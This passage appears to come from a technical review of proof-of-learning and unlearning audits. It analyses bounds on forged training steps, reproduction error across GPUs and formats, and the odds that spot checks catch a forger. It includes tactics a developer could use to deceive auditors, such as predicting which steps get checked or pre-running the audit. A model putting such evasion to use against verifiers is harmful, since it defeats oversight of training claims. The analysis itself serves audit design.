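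The second bound applies only when the target gradient is longer than ε. When the model predicts an example so well that its gradient is shorter than ε, z can point in any direction and matches become far more common. If the model has a bias, the only exact match for an example with a nonzero gradient is the example itself, but the volume bounds for near matches stay the same order.

### One hidden layer

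Dixit and colleagues extend the argument to a network with one layer of ReLU units. For any fixed pattern of units switched on and off, the weight gradient of an active unit is still a number times the input, so the linear-regression argument applies. They then add the volumes for all possible patterns, which again gives a coarse bound of order ε and a sharper one of order εᵈ, both multiplied by the number of patterns. That number can reach 2ⁿ for n hidden units if n is at most d. With 100 units, that maximum is about 10³⁰, which makes the coarse bound useless at ε = 10⁻⁶ unless the output weights or the data region are enormous.

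The coarse bound also requires the target gradient to be longer than ε, a condition the proposition omits. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit that is off for half of all inputs. Every input in that half has zero gradient, whatever its label. If the target gradient is shorter than ε, half of the region matches it to within ε, but the stated bound is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for R = 1, an output weight of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

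### The general bound

For other losses, the argument uses the variation matrix, M = ∇ₓ∇_w f. It has a row for each weight and a column for each data coordinate, and each entry gives how fast that weight's gradient changes with that coordinate. A small change h in the data changes the gradient by about Mh. The singular values of M measure how strongly the gradient responds to small moves along d perpendicular directions in data space. Where a singular value is near zero, the forger can move the data along that direction while barely changing the gradient.

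The theorem makes three assumptions about the region of weights and data under study:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable.
- M changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- At every point, at most r of the d stretch factors are smaller than some fixed γ > 0, and r is less than d.

An example from the paper shows why the last assumption is necessary. The loss is ¼‖w‖² plus e^(−‖x‖²) times the sum of the weights, so the data affect the gradient only through e^(−‖x‖²). With 784 weights, any two points more than about 4.2 from the origin have gradients within 10⁻⁶ of each other. A random point in the 784-dimensional unit cube is about 16 from the origin, so almost the whole cube belongs to one forging set.

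Under the three assumptions, the proof has two steps. Within a distance of about √(ε/L) of any point in the forging set, M describes the change in the gradient to within an error of order ε. Other matches in that neighborhood can differ by only about ε/γ in each of the d − r stiff directions, but by up to about √(ε/L) in the r slack ones. Their volume is therefore of order ε^(d−r) × ε^(r/2). Covering the whole region takes about ε^(−d/2) such neighborhoods, and multiplying the two gives

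volume of S_ε ≤ C ε^((d−r)/2)

for small enough ε. The second step costs half the exponent, because it allows for matches in every neighborhood. If matches occurred in only a fixed number of neighborhoods, the exponent would be d − r/2.

### Comparison with the pixel grid

With each pixel scaled to run from 0 to 1, all possible images lie in a cube of volume 1. Dividing each side into 256 brightness levels gives cells of volume 256⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁸⁸. For r = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound without its constant is (10⁻⁶)³⁹¹ = 10⁻²³⁴⁶. If the grid were placed at random, the average number of grid points in a set would be the set's volume divided by a cell's volume, which here is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. This suggests that a valid image would almost never match another one by accident.

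The suggestion depends heavily on r:

| Slack directions (r) | ε^((d−r)/2) | Divided by the volume of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²³⁵² | 10⁻⁴⁶⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻²³⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 154 | 10⁻¹⁸⁹⁰ | 10⁻² |
| 392 | 10⁻¹¹⁷⁶ | 10⁷¹² |
| 783 | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁸⁸⁵ |

Dixit and colleagues establish r = 2 only for linear regression. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, they show that at least one stretch factor exceeds γ, so r can be as large as d − 1. The guaranteed exponent is then only one half, as in the last row.

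The constant C matters just as much. For even d and a region of volume V, it is

C = 24ᵈ · (d/2)!/π^(d/2) · V · (L/2γ²)^(d/2) · (γ²/4L)^(r/2)

With d = 784, r = 2 and V = 1, this comes to about 10¹⁶¹⁷ × (L/γ²)³⁹¹. If L/γ² = 1, the full bound is about 10⁻⁷²⁹, which is more than 10¹¹⁵⁸ times the volume of a cell. The bound exceeds the volume of the whole cube if L/γ² is above about 73, and falls below the volume of one cell only if L/γ² is less than about 0.001. In linear regression, L is at least 1 and γ is at most the smallest prediction error in the region, so for the bound to fall below one cell, every prediction in the region would have to be wrong by more than 30. For a fixed ε, the bound grows without limit as d increases. To make it shrink for linear regression, the paper lets ε fall slightly faster than d^(−2.5).

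Even a volume bound well below one grid cell would not rule out a valid match, because the grid is not placed at random. The original image is a grid point in the set, and there can be others. In linear regression without a bias, the exact matches have zero volume, but they can include a second valid image. If every pixel value in the original is even, halving them all gives another valid image, and a suitable label makes its gradient exactly the same.

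### Minibatches

Replacing one example in a minibatch of B examples changes the average gradient by 1/B of the change in that example's gradient, so a tolerance of ε on the average allows an error of Bε in the replacement's gradient. With r = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound, ignoring its constant, exceeds the volume of a cell once B reaches 15 and is about 10⁻¹¹⁷³ at B = 1,000.

Allowing a tolerance on the weights loosens the condition further. At a learning rate of 0.01, a verifier who accepts a forging error of 10⁻⁶ in the weights accepts a mismatch of 10⁻⁴ in the average gradient. If only one data point in a minibatch of 100 is replaced, its gradient can differ from the original's by 10⁻², and the bound without its constant rises to 10⁻⁷⁸².

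If the forger replaces m examples, the data space has md dimensions. Dixit and colleagues show that the assumption about single examples leaves at most (m − 1)d + r slack directions. The exponent they can guarantee therefore stays at (d − r)/2 however many examples the forger replaces, while the cells become much smaller. For two images and r = 2, the bound without its constant is 10⁻²³⁴⁶, which is much larger than the volume of a cell, about 10⁻³⁷⁷⁶.

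The exponent can be better than this guarantee, up to a limit set by the number of weights. A model with n weights has at most n nonzero stretch factors, so at least md − n directions are slack if md is larger than n. For 100 MNIST images and a smooth network with as many weights as LeNet-5, that means at least 16,694 slack directions out of 78,400. Ignoring its constant, the best possible bound is about 10⁻¹⁸⁵¹¹⁸, or 10³⁶⁸⁸ times the volume of a cell. This gives no reason to think there are no matches, but the bound may be far too large, so it doesn't show that that many exist.

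### Losses with kinks

Many networks use activations that are not smooth everywhere. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, which leaves a kink at zero. Because the kinks take up no volume, Dixit and colleagues remove the points close to them or to the boundary of the data region and apply the earlier argument to the rest, which gives the same exponent. Their result does not cover deeper networks with ordinary ReLU, where a whole layer can output zero over a region of positive volume.

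The layers must be at least √(2ε/L) thick, which is about 0.0014 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1. In a 784-dimensional unit cube, about 89 percent of the volume lies within that distance of the surface. When the paper converts volume to probability, it counts everything in the removed layers as a possible match, and does so twice. With these values, the resulting bound is above 1, so it gives no information. A larger L makes the layers thinner but increases the constant C.

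### From volume to probability

Real data are not uniformly distributed, so a small set could still contain many likely examples. To exclude this, Dixit and colleagues assume that the data have a positive, continuous probability density whose logarithm changes by at most L_g per unit of distance within the region. The density then cannot have very sharp peaks, and

P(match) ≤ e^(L_g × diameter) × (volume of S_ε / volume of the region) + P(outside the region)

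The diameter is the greatest distance between any two points in the region. For uniform data, L_g is zero, so the exponential factor is 1. The last term is small if extreme examples are rare.

Images fit this assumption poorly. MNIST images have blank border pixels, so they lie in a slice of the cube that has no volume, and no density on the full 784 dimensions can describe them. The paper leaves data on lower-dimensional curved surfaces to future work. If images varied in only 20 independent directions and r were still 2, the bound without its constant would be 10⁻⁵⁴ instead of 10⁻²³⁴⁶. Accidental matches would still be very rare if the constant were not too large.

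Such a result would be most useful against a forger who draws fresh examples at random. If each draw had at most a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of matching, a billion draws would have at most a 10⁻⁴¹ chance. The result wouldn't limit a forger who works backward from the gradient, and the paper acknowledges that a forger can solve the equations directly. A small solution set also isn't necessarily hard to compute. For example, a system of linear equations with one solution has a solution set of zero volume, and a computer can find it quickly.

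### Do forgeries look unusual?

Dixit and colleagues conclude from these bounds that a forger "must rely on highly atypical data points". They propose that auditors run statistical tests on the listed minibatches to look for such points.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a set can be tiny without containing anything unusual. For example, the images that differ from an ordinary photograph by one brightness level in one pixel are a negligible fraction of all possible images, but they all look like ordinary photographs. Showing that forgeries look strange would require comparing typical matches with typical data, and the paper's bounds measure only how many matches there are.

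A test of whether data look natural would most clearly fail on replacements from the original dataset, because these are genuine examples. They include duplicates contributed by other people and gradient replicas. Wang and colleagues point out that a gradient replica need not resemble the deleted example, so their check compares gradients rather than appearances.

That check can miss a minibatch of genuine examples whose gradients match only on average. To counter this, Wang and colleagues propose using public randomness to select the minibatches. With a dataset of 1,024 examples and minibatches of ten, the forger would then have only 103 minibatches per epoch, instead of about 3.3 × 10²³ to choose from. They leave open how likely a random minibatch is to match approximately. The bounds from Dixit and colleagues could help answer that if someone measured r, L and γ for a real network.

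Statistical tests look more promising against invented data. Algebraic solutions with fractional or out-of-range pixels already fail the simpler check for valid pixel values, and a solution rounded to whole values might still contain noise that a statistical test could detect. But a forger with many solutions can choose the least conspicuous one. Forged steps are also rare, since deleting one image affects only 20 of the 12,000 steps in 20 epochs on MNIST with 100 images per minibatch. A test that caught all 20 forgeries but wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest minibatches would raise about 120 false alarms.

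Dixit and colleagues report no experiment in which a statistical test detects a forged minibatch. They say their bounds are consistent with earlier empirical findings, but those findings concern errors in recomputed weights, not whether the data look unusual.

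## How much does an honest rerun of training differ from the original?

For small networks trained in 32-bit arithmetic, an honest rerun of a single training step usually differs from the recorded checkpoint by about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. Using a 16-bit format can raise this reproduction error a thousandfold, and using a different model of graphics processor (GPU) can raise it ten to a hundred times. Very few single-step measurements exist for models with a billion weights or more.

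### Where the differences come from

Anything that changes the order in which a machine adds and rounds can change the weights. On a single GPU, the order can depend on which parts of the chip finish first. This happens in attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU divides the calculation of attention gradients among many small processors. Several of them compute parts of the same gradient, and each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run.

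*FoldAttention* (2026) measured the effect in three attention routines. The routines gave identical bits across three repeats for only 1 of 73, 3 of 141 and 11 of 136 input sizes. In a separate test of ten repeats, individual gradient entries changed by up to 3.9 × 10⁻³. Versions of two of the routines that add in a fixed order gave identical bits every time, but their worst error against a float32 calculation was about 0.25 percent, the same as without the fixed order.

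The software can also change the order of additions by choosing a different routine. Before running an operation, a machine learning framework often auto-tunes, which means it measures the speed of several routines and keeps the fastest. The routines may add in different orders, and if their speeds are close, the framework may choose a different one next time, for example because another program is using the GPU. Suliman and colleagues treat auto-tuning as the main cause of reproduction error.

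Rerunning training on a different chip can introduce further differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that GPUs with different numbers of computing units split a matrix multiplication into different pieces, and that differences in cache size change the timing. *Verde* (2025) adds that even on one device, the sequence of operations can depend on how the same numbers are arranged in memory.

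Chips may also use different instructions for the same formula. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which some instructions round once and others twice. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the machine rounds the product, 1.0201, before subtracting, and to 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end.

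Random numbers can cause a much larger difference. The same seed produces different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. If training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, the verifier may switch off different parts and compute a substantially different gradient. Srivastava and colleagues wrote their own dropout routine for the language model GPT-2 because PyTorch's random numbers varied for long inputs even with a fixed seed.

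When many GPUs train one model, each computes part of the gradient and they add the parts together. A verifier with fewer GPUs has to group these additions differently, which can change the rounding. *TTrace* (2025) compared a program that correctly split a network across devices with a single-device version. The results differed by about one machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store. Two programming errors caused differences about 100 times as large, so they were easy to distinguish from rounding in those tests.

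### Single steps on small networks

Suliman and colleagues measured reproduction error in four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. They trained each at a learning rate of 0.01, recomputed every step of the trace ten times, and reported the largest error. For float32, they used minibatches of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples.

The float32 errors ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The transformer had the largest errors, at most 10⁻⁶ with 50 examples per minibatch. Varying the minibatch size changed a network's error by at most a factor of ten. The number of weights had no clear effect, since the transformer's errors were larger than those of VGG-mini, which has almost nine times as many weights.

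For LeNet, an error of 10⁻⁸ is close to the smallest that float32 allows. If two weights near 0.1 round to the neighboring value, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ away, the checkpoints are about 10⁻⁸ apart even if the other 61,704 weights are identical. If the weights that differ were smaller, more of them could differ for the same error.

Errors were much larger in mixed precision, where the computer does much of the calculation in a 16-bit format:

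| Network and data | Weights | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, Adult | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, IMDB film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Not reported |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

bfloat16 has three fewer bits for the digits than float16, so its rounding errors should be about eight times as large. The measured ratio is 7.4 for LeNet and 8.1 for VGG-mini. It is 29 for the fully connected network, whose bfloat16 error also varied a lot between repeats.

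For LeNet, a rough calculation comes close to the measured errors in float16 and bfloat16. It assumes that the gradient has length 1 and that rounding changes it by one machine epsilon, which is about 0.001 in float16 and 0.008 in bfloat16. Multiplying by the learning rate of 0.01 gives errors of 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵. In float32 the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the spacing between adjacent float32 values near 0.1, so the final rounding of the weights probably accounts for most of the float32 error.

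If this is right, reproduction error in 16-bit training should grow in proportion to the learning rate and the length of the gradient, so an error measured in one training setup wouldn't carry over to another. Jia and colleagues also found that reproduction error depends on the learning rate. They suggest that a very high rate makes training unstable, so a tiny difference can lead to different weights after a few steps.

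Computing in higher precision than float32 reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded each layer's results to 32 bits. On a different type of GPU, about 25 results per step still rounded differently. Unless the researchers corrected these differences, the two runs drifted apart.

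### Deterministic mode and a second GPU

Frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which avoids auto-tuning and replaces routines that add numbers in no fixed order. Suliman and colleagues used it to train LeNet on each of two GPUs, an RTX 4090 and an older Tesla V100, and recomputed each trace on both. The table gives the order of magnitude of the largest error. The results were the same whichever GPU had produced the original trace.

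| Setting | Recomputed on the same GPU | Recomputed on the other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on, 100 images per minibatch | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning on, 1,000 images per minibatch | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic mode, 100 images per minibatch | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, deterministic mode gives the smallest error on one GPU and the largest across two. The mode only makes each GPU repeat its own order of additions, and the two GPUs may use different orders. If one GPU always added from the left and the other always from the right, as in the three-digit example from the first section, each would repeat its own result exactly, but their results would differ.

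This explains why the error across GPUs isn't zero, but not why it is ten times as large in deterministic mode as with auto-tuning. Each reported figure is the largest of ten repeats, so if auto-tuning had ever chosen the same routines as deterministic mode, it would presumably have produced the larger error too. Deterministic mode therefore probably used at least one routine that auto-tuning never chose in these tests. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports something similar in fine-tuning, where deterministic mode gave identical reruns, but its results differed from those of the default routines within the first few steps.

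Suliman and colleagues decline to name a cause because NVIDIA's GPU software is closed. One possibility is TensorFloat-32, a shortcut for matrix multiplication that keeps only 10 bits for the digits of each input. The RTX 4090 supports it, the V100 does not, and TensorFlow, the framework they used, allows it by default. If deterministic mode selected a routine that uses TensorFloat-32 and auto-tuning had selected one that doesn't, the error could easily rise tenfold. Rerunning the test with TensorFloat-32 switched off would show whether it is the cause.

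The tenfold increase comes from one small network and one pair of GPUs, so it may not generalize. There is more evidence that deterministic mode does not make runs match across different chips. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the seed and software version and turned on the deterministic settings. Their runs matched exactly on one type of GPU but diverged across three types, for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2.

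A software update can also change the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that PyTorch guarantees deterministic results only within one release on one platform. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) warns against expecting identical bits across framework versions or GPU designs.

Even on one machine, deterministic mode may not make every routine repeatable. The clearest example comes from inference (running a finished model), so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeated bfloat16 runs on NVIDIA's GH200 matched bit for bit at only 30 percent of positions, and that PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was an attention routine in an NVIDIA library, and disabling it made every position match.

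Deterministic mode can be slow, which is one reason developers leave it off. Qiang and colleagues report that it reduced the speed of the gradient calculation in one attention routine by up to 37.9 percent. In 2021, Jia and colleagues found a large computing overhead, a loss of more than one percentage point in accuracy, and a reproduction error that was still significant. But the fine-tuning experiments in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* ran no slower in deterministic mode.

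### A model with a billion weights

The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested is tiny by the standards of language models. The best evidence about a larger one comes from a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how far training runs from the same seed diverge. They trained a billion-parameter model three times from the same starting weights, with the same data order, code and settings, but did not turn on deterministic mode.

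After one step, the runs already differed in 93 to 96 of the model's 99 weight tensors. The distance between runs was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times the length of the full weight vector. To compare this with the earlier figures, suppose the typical weight is 0.02, a common size at the start of training. A vector of a billion such weights has a length of about 630, so the distance would be about 1.6 × 10⁻³. That is more than 1,000 times the largest float32 error in the small networks and nearly three times the largest bfloat16 error.

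The optimizer may matter more than model size. Language models normally train with Adam, which can greatly magnify rounding errors at the first step. At that step, its running averages contain only one gradient, so almost every weight moves by nearly the full learning rate, up or down depending on the gradient's sign.

Suppose rounding changes one gradient entry from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to −2 × 10⁻⁷. With plain SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the updated weight differs by 5 × 10⁻⁹. On Adam's first step, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the weight moves in the opposite direction and ends up almost 6 × 10⁻⁴ away from the original result, a difference over 100,000 times as large. The effect should weaken as Adam's running averages accumulate more gradients. A rerun also reproduces these averages inexactly, and measuring only the weights misses that error.

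Chang and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the first difference, but they suspect the attention routine, which adds parts of the gradient in no fixed order. After 100 steps, two runs on the same server differed by 1.9 × 10⁻² in relative terms, and runs on two servers with the same type of GPU differed by only slightly more, 2.0 × 10⁻².

The way developers divide work among GPUs seems to matter somewhat more. In a later stage of training, the same team changed only how the GPUs shared part of the work. The resulting model's distances from two earlier models were 1.16 and 1.25 times the distance between those two. Each run in these experiments used one server. Leading developers train on thousands of GPUs, and no one appears to have published single-step reproduction errors for runs of that size.

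### Several steps between checkpoints

All the single-step figures assume that the developer saved every checkpoint. If some are missing, the verifier has to repeat several steps before comparing results, and the error from each step affects the next. In the test by Chang and colleagues, the relative distance grew from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ after one step to 1.9 × 10⁻² after 100, a factor of about 7,600, which is equivalent to steady growth of 9.4 percent per step. These were the first 100 steps of training, and the rate may differ later.

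The weights differed starting at step 1, but the logged loss, recorded to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. A verifier who compared only the logged losses could therefore mistake the first few steps for an exact match.

Chang and colleagues repeated one full training run of 69,369 steps, and the final weights had little in common with the original's, at a relative distance of 1.34. Two runs from different seeds ended 1.42 apart, about what one would expect of unrelated lists of weights with the same length. The rerun used different hardware and software from the original, but a second rerun on the team's own system ended almost as far from the first rerun, at 1.32.

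Reruns diverge less when training is shorter and starts from an existing model. When the same team repeated the later training stages twice with the same seed, the results were 6.4 apart in absolute distance, compared with 34.3 when they changed the data order. Srivastava and colleagues also found that changing the GPU moved the weights much less than changing the data order did.

Other recent studies measured the finished models' performance rather than their weights. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) repeated 4-bit training of two language models three times each, on a trillion tokens per run. The final losses differed by 0.03 to 0.06 percent. *KALE* (2026) repeated the training of an image model seven times with a fixed data order. The gain on a test of reading house numbers ranged from 4.0 to 6.7 percentage points, a spread the authors attribute to GPU nondeterminism.

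Such scores are a poor guide to reproduction error. In the first full rerun by Chang and colleagues, loss on text held out from training stayed within 0.0082 of the original runs' average after step 10,000, which is about the same as the spread among the original runs. But the rerun's weights were almost as far from the original's as those of a model trained from a different seed.

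## Does approximate forging get past an audit?

Known forging methods usually fail if the verifier checks enough steps and sets the tolerance close to the error of an honest rerun. Suliman and colleagues measured that error on a set of training traces and forged steps from the same traces. The forgeries usually missed the recorded weights by much more than an honest rerun would. Those that came close were for steps where the forger had to replace only one example, particularly one the network already predicted well or one in a bfloat16 run.

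### Forged steps compared with honest reruns

The tests covered the random search by Thudi and colleagues and the method that swaps each deleted example for its nearest neighbor of the same class. The two performed about equally well. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* uses a faster version of the random search, with similar accuracy.

Suliman and colleagues took several minibatches, calculated each one's update at checkpoints throughout training, and tried to forge every update. They covered all of training because a single bad replacement at any point can expose the forger.

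| Format | Forger replaces every example | Forger replaces one example |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | At least 10,000 times the honest error | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times (minibatches of 2,000) |
| float16 | At least 10,000 times | Varied widely (minibatches of 100) |
| bfloat16 | About 100 times | About 1 to 10 times (minibatches of 100) |

The float16 figure for whole minibatches is surprisingly high. LeNet's largest honest error in float16 was 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, so a forging error 10,000 times as large would be 0.09. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two average gradients would have to be 9 apart. If LeNet's gradients had a length of about 1, as assumed in the rough calculation of its honest errors, they could be at most about 2 apart, which would limit the forging error to about 2,200 times the honest error. Either the gradients were much longer at the steps tested, or the gap is closer to three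 orders of magnitude than four. In both cases, a verifier could easily tell forged steps from honest ones.

The gap also depends on which honest rerun is used as the baseline. Thudi and colleagues stressed that forging errors can be below 10⁻⁴. An error of 10⁻⁴ would be 10,000 times the error from an honest rerun of LeNet on a single GPU, but only 100 times the error between two different GPUs in deterministic mode.

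### Why a single replacement can be hard to see

If the forger replaces one example in a minibatch of b, the forging error before rounding is

(η/b) × ‖g − g′‖

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the deleted example and g′ is the gradient of its replacement. The table gives the result for a learning rate of 0.01.

| Distance between the two gradients | Forging error, b = 100 | Forging error, b = 2,000 |
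|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

LeNet's honest error is about 10⁻⁸ in float32 and up to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16. To match it with 100 examples per minibatch, the forger needs a replacement whose gradient is within 0.0001 of the original's in float32, but only within 0.66 in bfloat16. With 2,000 examples per minibatch, the bfloat16 limit would rise to about 13, and almost any replacement might pass. This is a prediction, because the single-replacement tests in bfloat16 used minibatches of 100, and it assumes that honest error stays about the same as minibatches grow, as it roughly did in float32.

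Averaging helps less when the forger has to replace many examples. If the replacements are random, the typical error grows with the square root of their number, so replacing a whole minibatch of 2,000 gives about 45 times the error of replacing one example. Searching for good substitutes can reduce the error in both cases, but a forger replacing one example needs to find only one. Measured forging errors rose quickly with the forging fraction, the share of the minibatch that the forger had to replace.

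The deleted example's loss explains much of the remaining variation. In a classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so this difference has a length of about 0.95. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the length falls to about 0.001. The example then contributes almost nothing to the update, so the forger can swap it for any other example with a similarly small contribution.

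Suliman and colleagues found this relationship between loss and forging error in both LeNet and a transformer. They also checked whether forging was easier when the images in a dataset looked more alike, and found no correlation between pixel distance and forging error. So an image that looks like the deleted one is of little use to a forger unless its gradient is also similar.

Early in training from random weights, nearly every example has a high loss, so even an ordinary photograph is hard to replace. An unusual or mislabeled example may stay hard to replace throughout training. Fine-tuning could be easier to forge, because the existing model may already predict many of the new examples well at the first step.

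### From one step to a whole trace

A forger has to replace an example ten times if it appears once in each of ten epochs. If each replacement passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

That assumes the verifier checks every step, which Suliman and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible for large language models. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a partial audit ever uses a particular example. If the verifier repeats Q segments of k steps in each epoch, out of S steps, the chance over E epochs is

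1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

If the verifier checks a random tenth of the steps and training lasts ten epochs, the probability that it examines at least one forged step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Examining a forged step is not the same as catching it, because the step may pass. If the verifier checks a share s of the steps and each of n forged steps would pass with probability p, then

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − s(1 − p))ⁿ

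The results for ten forged steps are:

| Chance that a forged step passes when checked | All steps checked | Random tenth | Random hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 10% | 1% |

A verifier who checks a tenth of the steps has a reasonable chance of catching the forger only if most forged steps would fail the check.

These figures depend on three unsafe assumptions: that every forged step has the same chance of passing, that the results are independent, and that the forger can't predict which steps the verifier will choose.

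The chances are unlikely to be equal, because early replacements are harder. If the first has a 10 percent chance of passing and the other nine each have a 99 percent chance, the average is about 90 percent, but all ten pass only 9 percent of the time. For independent steps with a given average, equal chances give the forger the best odds of passing every step.

But the results probably aren't independent either, because some examples are easier to replace than others at every step. Suppose the owner can always replace 90 percent of examples and can never replace the other 10 percent. A randomly chosen deletion then succeeds 90 percent of the time, regardless of the number of epochs. The owner can also run the audit beforehand on similar hardware, submit the forged trace only if every step passes, and otherwise retrain honestly.

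The verifier's choice of steps may be predictable too. If the verifier checks the largest updates, as in proof-of-learning, the owner can identify them from the checkpoints. Forging doesn't change which updates are largest, because the forged trace contains the same checkpoints. If a tenth of the steps will be checked and the deleted example's positions are unrelated to update size, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of the ten minibatches containing it will be checked. In that case, the owner would know in advance and could list almost any valid data in their place. Choosing steps at random after the owner has committed to the trace removes this advantage.

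Random checks are also less likely to catch a forgery that changes fewer steps. If a model trains on its data only once, a deleted example appears in one step, so a verifier who checks a random tenth of the trace has at most a 10 percent chance of catching the forgery. But the forger can't rely on the model having learned the example before that step.

A large deletion is much harder to hide. Suppose a publisher's works make up 1 percent of the examples and each minibatch has 100 examples. About 63 percent of minibatches then contain at least one of the works, so in a run of 6,000 steps the owner has to forge about 3,800. Even if each forged step had an independent 90 percent chance of passing, a verifier who checked only a random 1 percent of the steps would catch the owner about 98 percent of the time.

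### When forging errors add up

The usual audit reloads a recorded checkpoint before each step, so errors don't build up. A verifier could instead load only the initial weights and train on the listed minibatches to the end. The replay would then diverge from the recorded checkpoints at the first forged step, and the forger chose all the later replacement minibatches to suit the recorded weights, which the replay would no longer have.

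The replay's drift depends on the shape of the loss. Dixit and colleagues prove that the drift stays small if the loss for each example is strongly convex, which means it curves upward in every direction at no less than some fixed positive rate. Each training step then pulls nearby runs together. Their theorem assumes that the forger uses the same substitute each time the deleted example appears. If the learning rate is at most 1/L, where L is the loss's greatest curvature, and the later replacements match closely enough, the final weights of the two runs differ by less than the distance between the two examples' gradients at the first replacement.

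The condition on later replacements is strict. The gradients must match to within μ times the current distance between the two runs, which may have become tiny by then. A simpler argument gives a similar result without this condition. If every replacement's gradient is within δ of the original's, a step takes runs that are a distance D apart to a distance of at most

(1 − ημ)D + ηδ

The first term is the effect of the bowl, and the second is the new forging error. If D is at most δ/μ, so is the new distance, and the runs never get further apart than that. With ημ = 0.01, a forging error of 10⁻⁶ shrinks to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ over the 600 steps of an MNIST epoch.

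The published proof uses 1 − ηL, instead of 1 − ημ, as the factor by which the distance between two runs shrinks at an ordinary step. This cannot be right in general, because at a learning rate just below 1/L it would make any two nearby runs almost identical after one step. The theorem still holds, since it only requires that the runs not move apart.

Few common models meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. Even linear regression doesn't meet them if it has more than one weight and trains on one example at a time, because some changes to the weights leave that example's prediction unchanged. Penalizing large weights, a common practice, makes the loss strongly convex.

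Deep networks behave differently because their loss has many valleys, and a tiny change near the ridge between two valleys can determine where training ends. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that has valleys near −2 and 2. Starting from a weight of 0.0001, training ends near −2 if the first data point is −0.5 and near 2 if it is 0.2. The pulls of the two valleys almost cancel at the starting point, so the first data point determines the direction.

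*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity in real networks. They trained two copies of a small image network, ResNet-20, with all the randomness fixed, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Changing one weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different valleys, which they detected by checking whether the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10 percent of the initial weights' scale mattered.

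*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early change of 10⁻⁷ can lead to a similar split. Many float32 errors in honest replays are at least that large, so an honest replay from the start would often diverge too. Baluta and colleagues saw such divergence from even smaller rounding differences. Unless honest replays are bit-exact, a long replay that ends with different weights is poor evidence of forgery.

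A long replay might work better for fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although longer pre-training made some language models less stable. They also found that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially over training, so a verifier can't safely predict the final drift from its growth over the first few steps.

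If the trace contains only every k-th checkpoint, the verifier has to replay k steps at a time, and the position of the forged step matters. The gap between Chang and colleagues' language model runs grew by an average of 9.4 percent per step over the first 100 steps. At that rate, an honest error at the start of a 50-step segment would be about 80 times as large by the end. A tolerance that allows for this growth could let a forged minibatch in the last position pass, because its error has had no time to grow. The forger could also use other minibatches in the segment to correct an earlier error before the next saved checkpoint. Dixit and colleagues mention such repairs but leave their analysis to future work.

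### Claims that a developer has deleted data

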